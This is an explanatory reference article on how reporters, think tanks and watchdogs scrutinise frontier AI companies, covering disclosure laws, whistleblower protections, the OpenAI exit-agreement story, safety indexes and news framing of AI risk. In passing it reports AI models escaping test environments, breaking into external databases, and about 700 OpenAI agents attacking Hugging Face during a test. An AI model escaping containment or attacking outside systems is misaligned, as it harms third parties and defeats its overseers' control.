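# How journalists and think tanks watch frontier AI companies, and how the news has framed AI risk in the 2020s

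## What it means to watch AI companies from outside

A frontier AI company trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and code, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are among the best known. These few companies know far more about their systems than anyone else does, and a good deal of what the public hears about the risks comes from people who try to check the companies from outside. Independent scrutiny means checking by people whom the company neither employs nor directs, though independence is a matter of degree.

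### What companies publish and what they keep

In the United States, AI companies' duty to publish comes from state law. The federal administration has favoured voluntary safeguards, and the bills in Congress that would require audits or incident reports had not become law by late November 2026, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. One Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

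California's *SB 53* (2025), which other states have followed, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or comparable crime unsupervised, or escaping control. With each new model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card, the document in which a company reports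 a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

How much a reader learns from these documents depends heavily on the company. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe the kind of material they removed and why. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

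New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with the same two thresholds. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost $3 million. Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI give a safety report to the AI Office, the EU regulator, before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP.

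Any disclosure beyond these legal requirements is voluntary. The major developers were publishing safety frameworks before any California law required it. The legislature noted this in SB 53, but complained that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. Companies still choose how detailed a system card is, which research they release, and whether to tell the public about an accident that the law lets them keep private.

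California's SB 53 does not require a company to announce that it has begun training a model. The company must publish a report on a model only when it deploys it, which the statute defines as making it available to a third party, so a model used only by the company's own staff needs no such report, however capable it is. The state receives a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that outsiders can learn about a model on sale without its maker's cooperation, because users complain, researchers test it and competitors examine it. They have none of these sources for an internal model, and regulators cannot find out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them.

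That gap may grow. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, and participants also named the need to earn money from the models, leaks, and a culture of boasting as pressures against keeping them internal.

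Accidents are harder to see from outside than the reporting deadlines suggest. In November 2026 the California governor's announcement of new safety proposals cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Yet under SB 53 a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without death or injury, an incident counts only if the harm is catastrophic in scale, or if the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident the leading companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths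 or damage above $1 billion. A company may therefore not have to report a break-in to California if nobody is injured. Reports that do reach the state are exempt from public-records requests, though the state will produce an anonymised yearly summary from 2027.

Staff dissent also rarely becomes public. SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they take a serious concern to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act on it. It does not extend this protection to employees who go to reporters. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed the narrow range of eligible employees to late amendments. California's general labour law still protects other employees who report violations.

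### Who watches

Reporters cultivate sources, read documents and publish what they find. *Covering AI* (2026), a podcast episode from the law and security publication Lawfare, introduced two reporters as people who help lawmakers, regulators and civil society keep track of the field. Think tanks study policy and publish analysis. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), for example, is a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53. Watchdog nonprofits follow the companies' conduct and campaign for rules. One of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). Outside evaluators are organisations that test a company's model or investigate its conduct without being part of the company. Government institutes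 do similar work with a public mandate. New York has launched a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Insiders are current or former employees who speak out about what they saw at work.

People move between these groups, the companies and funders. The author notes to the Carnegie report list one writer who has since joined Anthropic, an adviser who is now at OpenAI, and two writers who are now at Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker. There can also be financial ties. A publisher may have a licensing deal, under which an AI company pays to use its articles. A think tank may take grants from donors in effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with given resources and some of whose donors fund work on AI risk. People disagree sharply about how much either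 arrangement compromises the recipient.

### Five steps and five tests

Outside monitoring works only if somebody learns of a fact, verifies it, publishes it, explains it correctly and gets a response. A draft federal law that Anthropic wrote went through all five steps in the autumn of 2026, most of them in a few days.

Anthropic had given a draft AI regulatory bill to a small number of congressional offices. Someone passed a version to the press, and Politico ran the story. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, linked to the full text in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, where he described it as a bill that Anthropic was "purportedly" circulating. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, later publicly confirmed the draft.

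Mowshowitz admitted that he had not had time to read the bill and relied on others who had, and they disagreed about it. Ketan Ramakrishnan thought it "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock called it pretty reasonable, though weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, on rulemaking and emergency shutdown, and better on auditors' access to information. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the same statement from Cimino, in which he said Anthropic would revise its language on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, to make clearer that states keep an important role. Outside criticism had led the company to agree to this change, though it did not satisfy Mowshowitz.

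This was an easy case because the evidence was a document that was already outside the company, and anyone with legal training could judge it. A claim about how an unreleased model behaves in training has none of these advantages.

Each step can fail in its own way, and the failures suggest five tests to apply to any group that watches:

- Access: can the group get at the fact itself, or must it wait for a leak or for the company to speak?
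- Expertise: can it tell whether the fact is true and what it means?
- Independence: is it free to publish what the company, or its own funder, would rather keep quiet?
- Speed: does the public learn in time for the knowledge to matter?
- Consequence: does anything change afterwards, such as a safeguard, a release date or a law?

These tests are this reference's own and don't come from any statute or published standard. They also conflict with one another. For example, an evaluator who works inside a company under contract gains access but loses some independence, and a writer who comments on a bill before reading it is faster but less accurate.

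### Framing and agenda-setting

Even a correct explanation involves choices. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, gave the definition that much of the research uses: to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of a problem, account of its causes, moral judgement or remedy. Suppose that a model under test gets out of its sealed environment and breaks into another firm's database. Three invented headlines could all be accurate:

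| Headline | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI leader loses ground as test breach delays launch" | A company falls behind its rivals | An engineering slip | Clumsy | Fix the flaw and release the model |
| "AI model broke into customer records" | People's data is exposed | Careless testing | Negligent | Fines, compensation, stricter test rules |
| "AI slips its makers' control, and researchers fear worse" | Humans may lose control of AI | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Reckless | A pause or binding limits |

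The first story is about a business race. The second is about present harms, the damage AI already does, which also includes fraud, deepfakes (faked images, sound or video of real people), biased decisions and harm to vulnerable users. The third points to extinction risk, the possibility that AI kills all or nearly all humans. Many sources use the term "existential risk", which also includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Real coverage divides in the same way. In their headlines, Politico wrote that Anthropic "quietly pitches" its draft law, Baker Botts wrote that the company "proposes" it, and Mowshowitz called it "unacceptable and troubling".

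Framing can change decisions. Entman recounts an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease expected to kill 600 people. Subjects chose between a programme with a certain outcome and a gamble. When told the programme would save 200 people, 72 percent chose it, compared with 22 percent when told that 400 would die under it. But Entman also warned that a frame in a text is not guaranteed to influence the audience, who bring their own ideas.

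Agenda-setting is the news's influence on which subjects people think about, rather than on their opinions of those subjects. McCombs and Shaw (1972) first tested the idea empirically in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and measured how prominently the news that served those voters treated each issue. The two correlated at 0.967, close to a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw cautioned that this did not prove the effect, since they had compared whole groups rather than individuals. Later work also studied which attributes of an issue the news stresses, which brought it closer to framing, as Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) describe in *Agenda-Setting Research*. Agenda-setting concerns whether the imagined break-in leads the news for a week or never appears, while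 framing concerns which of the three headlines it gets.

### What the critics dispute

In Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the researcher Felix Simon says the press tends to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny. Marisa Porto, who holds a chair in local news at the University of North Carolina, sees too little follow-up on whether products worked and whether people adopted them. She attributes this to the pace of announcements and newsrooms' limited resources. Testing these informed impressions requires content analysis, which sorts a sample of news items by fixed rules and counts the results.

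Other critics think the press spreads panic. Simon wrote in 2023 that coverage of a new technology first splits into utopia and dystopia and becomes more nuanced only months later, and Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic wants reporters to stay with what is possible now. The two complaints overlap. Warzel notes that prominent people in AI told the public that their product would put most people out of work, and a reporter who prints such a forecast both passes on a company claim and alarms the reader. Warzel still thinks reporters have to ask about such forecasts. Some of the alarm is also based on evidence. Ziosi and colleagues write that risks once hypothetical are now documented, and cite models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into external databases without authorisation.

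Some people think that nobody outside the companies can see enough to judge them. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that outside oversight of internal models is limited, and they ask companies to disclose these models' capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The Californian proposals of November 2026 go further and would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

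Defenders of the lighter approach have a reasonable case. Ziosi and colleagues argue that companies hold much of the expertise, and that writing rules too early can lock in bad policy, while waiting too long leaves people exposed. They therefore favor a system in which companies disclose information and governments verify it, with requirements strengthened as evidence comes in. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Some secrecy also has a purpose, since a published incident report could show an attacker where the weakness is.

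Anyone can check the complaints about the press against its published coverage. The complaint about access is harder to settle, because outsiders can't count incidents they never hear about.

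## How reporters find out what AI companies do

Reporters have no legal right to enter an AI company or see its files. They depend on people who leak documents or talk, on lawsuits and public records, on what they can observe in the company's products, and on what the company chooses to tell them. Good investigations usually combine several of these sources because each has different weaknesses.

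### Six routes out of a company

A leaked document gives a reporter exact wording, dates and signatures, which people rarely remember precisely. The reporter can compare it with copies from other people, ask specialists whether the contents make sense, and ask the company to comment. Even a genuine document only proves what someone wrote, and the company may have acted differently. The leaker also chooses which pages to pass on. If few people had a copy, the employer may be able to work out who leaked it.

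Present and former staff can explain why managers made a decision and describe things nobody wrote down. To check what they say, a reporter asks several people separately, looks for someone who disagrees, and compares their accounts with the company's public statements. Sources may share a grievance, or know less than an outsider would expect. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that even inside the company it was hard to tell what it had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, and who was responsible.

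Lawsuits can force companies to disclose documents that nobody would leak. In discovery, the stage when the parties gather evidence, each side can demand the other's documents and question its people under oath. Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, revealed a journal kept by Greg Brockman, the company's president. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) reported that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI in March 2026 to hand over the journal in separate litigation. In May she ordered the company to produce testimony that Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive gave in the Musk case, which OpenAI had by then won, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026).

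Court papers are seldom forged, so reporters mainly need to read them alongside the other side's filings. But the subjects that come up depend on the dispute, and documents produced under a court order go to the opposing lawyers, who may have to keep them confidential. Testimony can also reveal little. Wang found that a witness OpenAI had chosen to speak for it was not properly prepared, and that a pattern of objections had frustrated the questioning.

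Public records such as tax returns, company registrations and letters to officials help reporters compare what a company tells government with what it tells everyone else. While California was still negotiating SB 53, OpenAI wrote to the governor's office asking the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European code of practice. A former AI policy researcher posted the letter online. Goldman (2025) reported in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* that OpenAI's head of global affairs later wrote that the company had "worked to improve" the bill. Readers could compare that claim with the letter. The office that received a letter can confirm that it is genuine. But private companies file little, and lawmakers exempt some of those filings from public disclosure, including the incident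 reports that SB 53 requires.

Reporters can learn some facts without a source inside the company because products and computer systems leave traces. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in 2025, Brett Neely, who edits AI coverage at the American public broadcaster NPR, asked the tool for grainy security footage of people stuffing a ballot box. It produced the video at once, Neely says in *For reporters covering AI, keeping up with story*. The best check on such a test is for other people with access to repeat it. However, a single bad output does not show how often the problem occurs. An internal model also leaves traces outside the company mainly when it interacts with someone else's systems.

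Companies also brief reporters. A briefing is quick, and the company can explain technical points that outsiders would struggle with. In April 2025, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company's internal safety advisory group had been working under a new head for two months. But the company decides what to include, and a reporter with no document or second source can do little more than attribute the claim. The complaint that the press repeats developers' claims is strongest in these cases.

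### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI. They had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. Leike at first posted only that he had resigned, and other former employees also said little. On 17 May Piper (2024) reported a reason for their silence in Vox, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen OpenAI's agreement for departing staff, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned.

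Piper also had a named source, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He confirmed publicly that he had given up a large sum to leave without signing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his stake at nearly $2 million. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, an article on a later departure, the terms became public only because Kokotajlo refused to sign and then gave Piper details.

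OpenAI did not answer Piper before publication, but afterwards a spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a new policy. When she asked whether the policy was new, the spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." On 18 May Altman acknowledged that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it, that he had not known about it, and that he should have.

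Sources gave Vox hundreds of pages of documents that could test that last claim, and on 22 May Vox published the important ones. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. The incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity contained a similar clause, and another that let OpenAI reduce any dismissed employee's holdings to zero at its sole discretion. Altman had signed those papers on 10 April 2023.

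The emails and letters also showed how OpenAI used the terms. In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and when employees asked for more time to find a lawyer, company representatives reminded them of the deadline or of the risk to their equity. When one man got legal advice and declined to sign, OpenAI threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional events where holders of a private company's shares can sell them. So Altman's statement that nobody had lost vested equity could be literally true even though a former employee held shares he could not sell.

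Besides establishing that the papers were real, Vox's Piper asked four specialists in employment law whether such terms were normal, and one called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". She traced the authority the company claimed in the exit letter to its incorporation papers, and then to their signature page. She also asked OpenAI how the clauses could have been included without Altman knowing, and it did not answer directly. Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but he may not have read or remembered every clause. Vox therefore wrote that the documents complicated the executives' account. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* went further, saying they suggested Altman knew about the clauses.

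OpenAI changed its policy the next day. It promised former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also removed those terms from its standard exit papers. The release covered a majority of past employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), except where both sides had promised not to disparage each other. Kwon apologised for the distress. OpenAI gave Vox a weaker assurance about tender offers, saying that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as others and that it did not expect this to change.

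The company dropped the policy six days after the first story, but by Kwon's account the provision had existed for about five years. The agreement had kept people from speaking, and reporters moved quickly once someone was willing to accept the consequences of doing so.

### Computing power, safety tests and chips

When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, it promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), published in Fortune on 21 May 2024, reported that the team never got close to this. About half a dozen sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that leaders routinely turned down its requests for extra chips, even though it was far below its promised share. Leike's public complaint that his team had been "struggling for compute" supported their account. OpenAI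 did not respond to Fortune.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever defined how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant an equal share each year, or almost nothing for three years and most of it in the fourth, so a company that made this promise could claim to be on schedule for a long time. All the sources agreed that the team was short of chips, but another source disagreed with the rest about when the shortage began. Five said the aftermath of November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman and staff pressure brought him back, had made it worse, while this source said the shortage had been there from the start. OpenAI had already disbanded the team of about 25 people when the article appeared, so the article could not help them get more chips.

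A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's summary, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing, but testers had only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quoted a current tester who called this "reckless". When Obsolete asked about the story, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dealing with dangerous capabilities.

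The length of a test is an imperfect measure of its quality, since better tools can fit more work into a week. People involved in the tests provided stronger evidence when they described them as less thorough and short of resources. In 2024 the Washington Post had already reported that OpenAI's safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests of GPT-4o, and Futurism repeated one insider's claim that the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. In 2026 outside evaluators told NPR's Huo Jingnan that they also got too little time with new models.

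An important investigation in 2026 concerned Nvidia, which supplies chips to AI companies. On 29 October the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer and already faced allegations that it had helped get restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged the relationship to employees, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation, and he resigned on 12 November. It says that the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it, and that members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter export controls.

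Readers cannot examine an intelligence finding. Huang's message confirmed the relationship, but it could not show whether the officials were right about the woman. The story also drew on government knowledge, which reporters rarely have when they cover a company's safety tests. That may change somewhat in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies using subpoenas.

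### What keeps sources and critics quiet

Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared for their jobs, their equity or both. OpenAI backed down on non-disparagement two days after his article, which removed one threat, but the duty to keep the company's secrets remained. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, complained in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

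Losing a job is a more ordinary fear. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link to her objections. She denies the accusation. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty is itself a warning to all remaining employees.

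Reporters also have something to lose. A company that dislikes their work can deny them interviews, early looks at new models and replies before a deadline. It is hard to establish how often this softens a story, because the effect would be that reporters leave some questions unasked. Some AI companies also influence whether the public sees a story. Marisa Porto, the journalism professor, told Straight Arrow that firms such as Google and Meta can change what appears on their sites and therefore what people talk about.

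In 2025 OpenAI alarmed its critics by subpoenaing documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). All the subpoenas arose from the Musk lawsuit. One went to Encode, a group with three full-time employees that had worked on the bill SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was sitting down to dinner with his wife when a sheriff's deputy served him with his own subpoena, which demanded his private communications about the bill.

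A subpoena required the Midas Project, a watchdog group run by Tyler Johnston, to account for all its funding, including how much each donor gave and when, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. Johnston pointed out that the group's public tax form showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, which would be improbably little for a front organisation of Musk's. The subpoena also demanded documents and messages about OpenAI's governance. Johnston said this meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the group had spoken to about the company's restructuring. Such a list could be used to find reporters' sources.

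Kwon defended the subpoenas in a public post. He wrote that Encode had supported Musk in the lawsuit and that its funding was not "fully disclosed", so OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with someone who had a competing commercial interest. He added that subpoenas are a standard way to gather information in litigation. Encode had filed a brief backing some of Musk's arguments, which gave OpenAI a reason to ask who funded the group. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode, which refused to hand over any documents.

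Kwon's explanation fits questions about money much better than a demand for messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that the affair "doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Koenig (2025) reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that a magistrate judge had separately limited OpenAI's inquiries in August 2025, postponing discovery about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI and any part Meta played in it. That ruling did not decide whether the demands on the nonprofits were proper.

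The San Francisco Standard reported on the subpoenas in September. Encode's Calvin waited to give his full account until 10 October, after the governor had signed SB 53. He did not want a quarrel with OpenAI to overshadow the bill.

### What the law protects

SB 53's narrow protection would not have helped the people who gave Vox the exit papers, because they went to a reporter and their complaint was about contracts.

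Older whistleblower laws generally protect people who report a violation of the law, but the signers of the 2024 open letter pointed out that many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. These laws may not protect an employee who warns that a lawful product launch is dangerous.

A federal bill would fill part of that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Judiciary Committee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors. SB 53 covers a much narrower group. The federal bill would protect people who report what they reasonably believe to be security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology,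 breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to public safety. Legal 500 stresses the lack of a safe path to the federal government, so the bill would mainly help people who approach officials rather than those who call a newspaper.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

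Another federal proposal could weaken state law in the meantime. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft in June 2026 that would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The final wording would determine whether SB 53's protection for employees is overridden along with the rest of that law. Obernolte also co-sponsors the whistleblower bill.

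### Working on the beat

Nobody seems to have published a count of the reporters who cover frontier AI. Outlets such as The Information and NBC News have specialists, but NPR assigns the subject to a team whose wider beat is power and influence. NPR has also accepted a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism for its AI coverage.

Neely said the AI beat had sped up sharply in the autumn of 2026, after the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew wide attention. NPR's news programmes wanted more coverage, some of it basic explanation, such as a conversation about why people fear for humanity and which fears are exaggerated. He also thought reporters could no longer separate the politics of AI from the business, so the same people now have to follow elections, regulation and what happens inside the companies.

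A lack of technical knowledge is a harder limit. Neely said his team did not immediately realize how serious it was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and needed a few days to respond in a way he was happy with. The information came out in fragments and was hard to understand. Because NPR promises news made by people, he also uses chatbots less than listeners might expect and never writes or edits with them. This practice protects the work from machine errors, but it probably leaves an editor with less everyday experience of the systems he covers.

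Competition makes the shortage of time worse. Porto told Straight Arrow that a story can suffer if it is even a day late. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic described reporters swarming around whatever fills their own social media feeds, so many of them write the same article. The same pressure discourages follow-up. Piper's article with the signatures was a follow-up, published five days after her first on the exit agreements, when Altman had already apologised and the story might have ended.

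## What think tanks and watchdog groups produce

Think tanks and watchdog groups rely less on confidential information than reporters do. Most of them read what companies have already published and compare it with a standard, an earlier promise or a competitor's documents. Some grade companies, some check whether companies keep their promises, some analyse policy for officials, and some write scenarios or run campaigns to raise awareness. Because the evidence is public, sceptics can repeat the work, but these groups will miss anything a company leaves out of its publications.

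### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that seeks to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The summer 2026 edition, its fourth, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports, scores on standard safety tests, and a survey that five of the nine companies answered.

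Seven outside experts then graded each company in the domains they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The experts included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Robert Trager, who studies international governance. The institute converted their letter grades to points, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averaged the points within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

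| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four grades fell and only Meta's rose. The report also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached agreed danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with these changes and then covered the grades.

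The Foundation Model Transparency Index has a narrower focus and measures how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and other American universities scored ten companies on 100 points about how they build a model, how it works and how people use it. The best scores that year ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

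The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Their mean score was 41, which is 17 points lower than in 2024 and 4 points higher than in 2023. IBM scored 95. The researchers made several indicators stricter, which may explain some of the drop since 2024. Rankings are easier to compare across editions. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 among the six companies included in every edition, and they now rank last and second-to-last. Meta, for example, published no technical report on its Llama 4 model.

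According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers prepared the other six, including Anthropic's. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Kevin Klyman, one of the researchers, took a job at Google in October 2025. It adds that the team had settled all scores before he started and that a co-author had independently reviewed his contributions.

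The two indexes rate the same companies quite differently. OpenAI ranks second for safety practices but near the bottom of the long-standing group for transparency. IBM is not in the safety index because companies are chosen for it mainly for having the most capable models.

### What OpenAI's C can establish

The reviewers gave OpenAI a C+ for risk assessment, C for current harms, C+ for safety frameworks, D+ for existential safety, C for governance and B- for information sharing. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall grade, so the ten indicators under information sharing together carry the same weight as the four under existential safety.

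OpenAI's average of 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, and its grade is still given as a C+ in one sentence of the Future of Life Institute's text. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on serious incidents and on military use, since the winter edition, so the lower grade doesn't prove that OpenAI behaved worse than it had six months before. The gap between OpenAI and Mistral is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because it is almost two points and no small change to the method would close it.

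The grade also mixes conduct with disclosure. Under information sharing, a company gets credit for publishing the rules its models should follow, signing the European code of practice and answering the institute's survey. These steps help outsiders, but none makes a model safer by itself. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people, until scientists broadly agree it is safe. The Future of Life Institute organised that statement, so here it is grading companies on support for its own campaign.

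The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the group that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. Averaging the grades limits any one reviewer's effect, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check how large that effect was.

The risk assessment domain comes closer to measuring what companies do. OpenAI led it because it tested for a broader range of dangers and worked with various outside testers. But the evidence came largely from OpenAI, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful. In July, a few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, about 700 of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had run many tests, as the reviewers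 said, but readers could not tell from its grade whether the test environment would contain the agents.

A company that discloses more about its testing can give reviewers more to criticise than one that says nothing. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use of its models. The disclosure showed that outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use", and the institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks earlier.

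It is hard to find a company that changed its practices because of a grade. Five companies published or updated safety frameworks before the summer edition, but the institute notes that American and European legal deadlines were approaching, which is a more likely cause. Companies have responded more visibly to the survey. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, counted five companies taking part for the first time in the winter edition. The total was again five in the summer, although xAI had stopped answering.

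The transparency index has a clearer connection to law. Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The governor had commissioned the report, and its recommendations informed SB 53.

### Checking releases against promises

A group tracking a company's commitment first saves its exact wording and date, since companies revise their web pages. The group then works out what triggers the commitment, such as a major release or a certain level of danger. When a model comes out, the group looks for the promised document or safeguard and asks the company about anything missing. Most disputes are about whether the commitment applied to that release.

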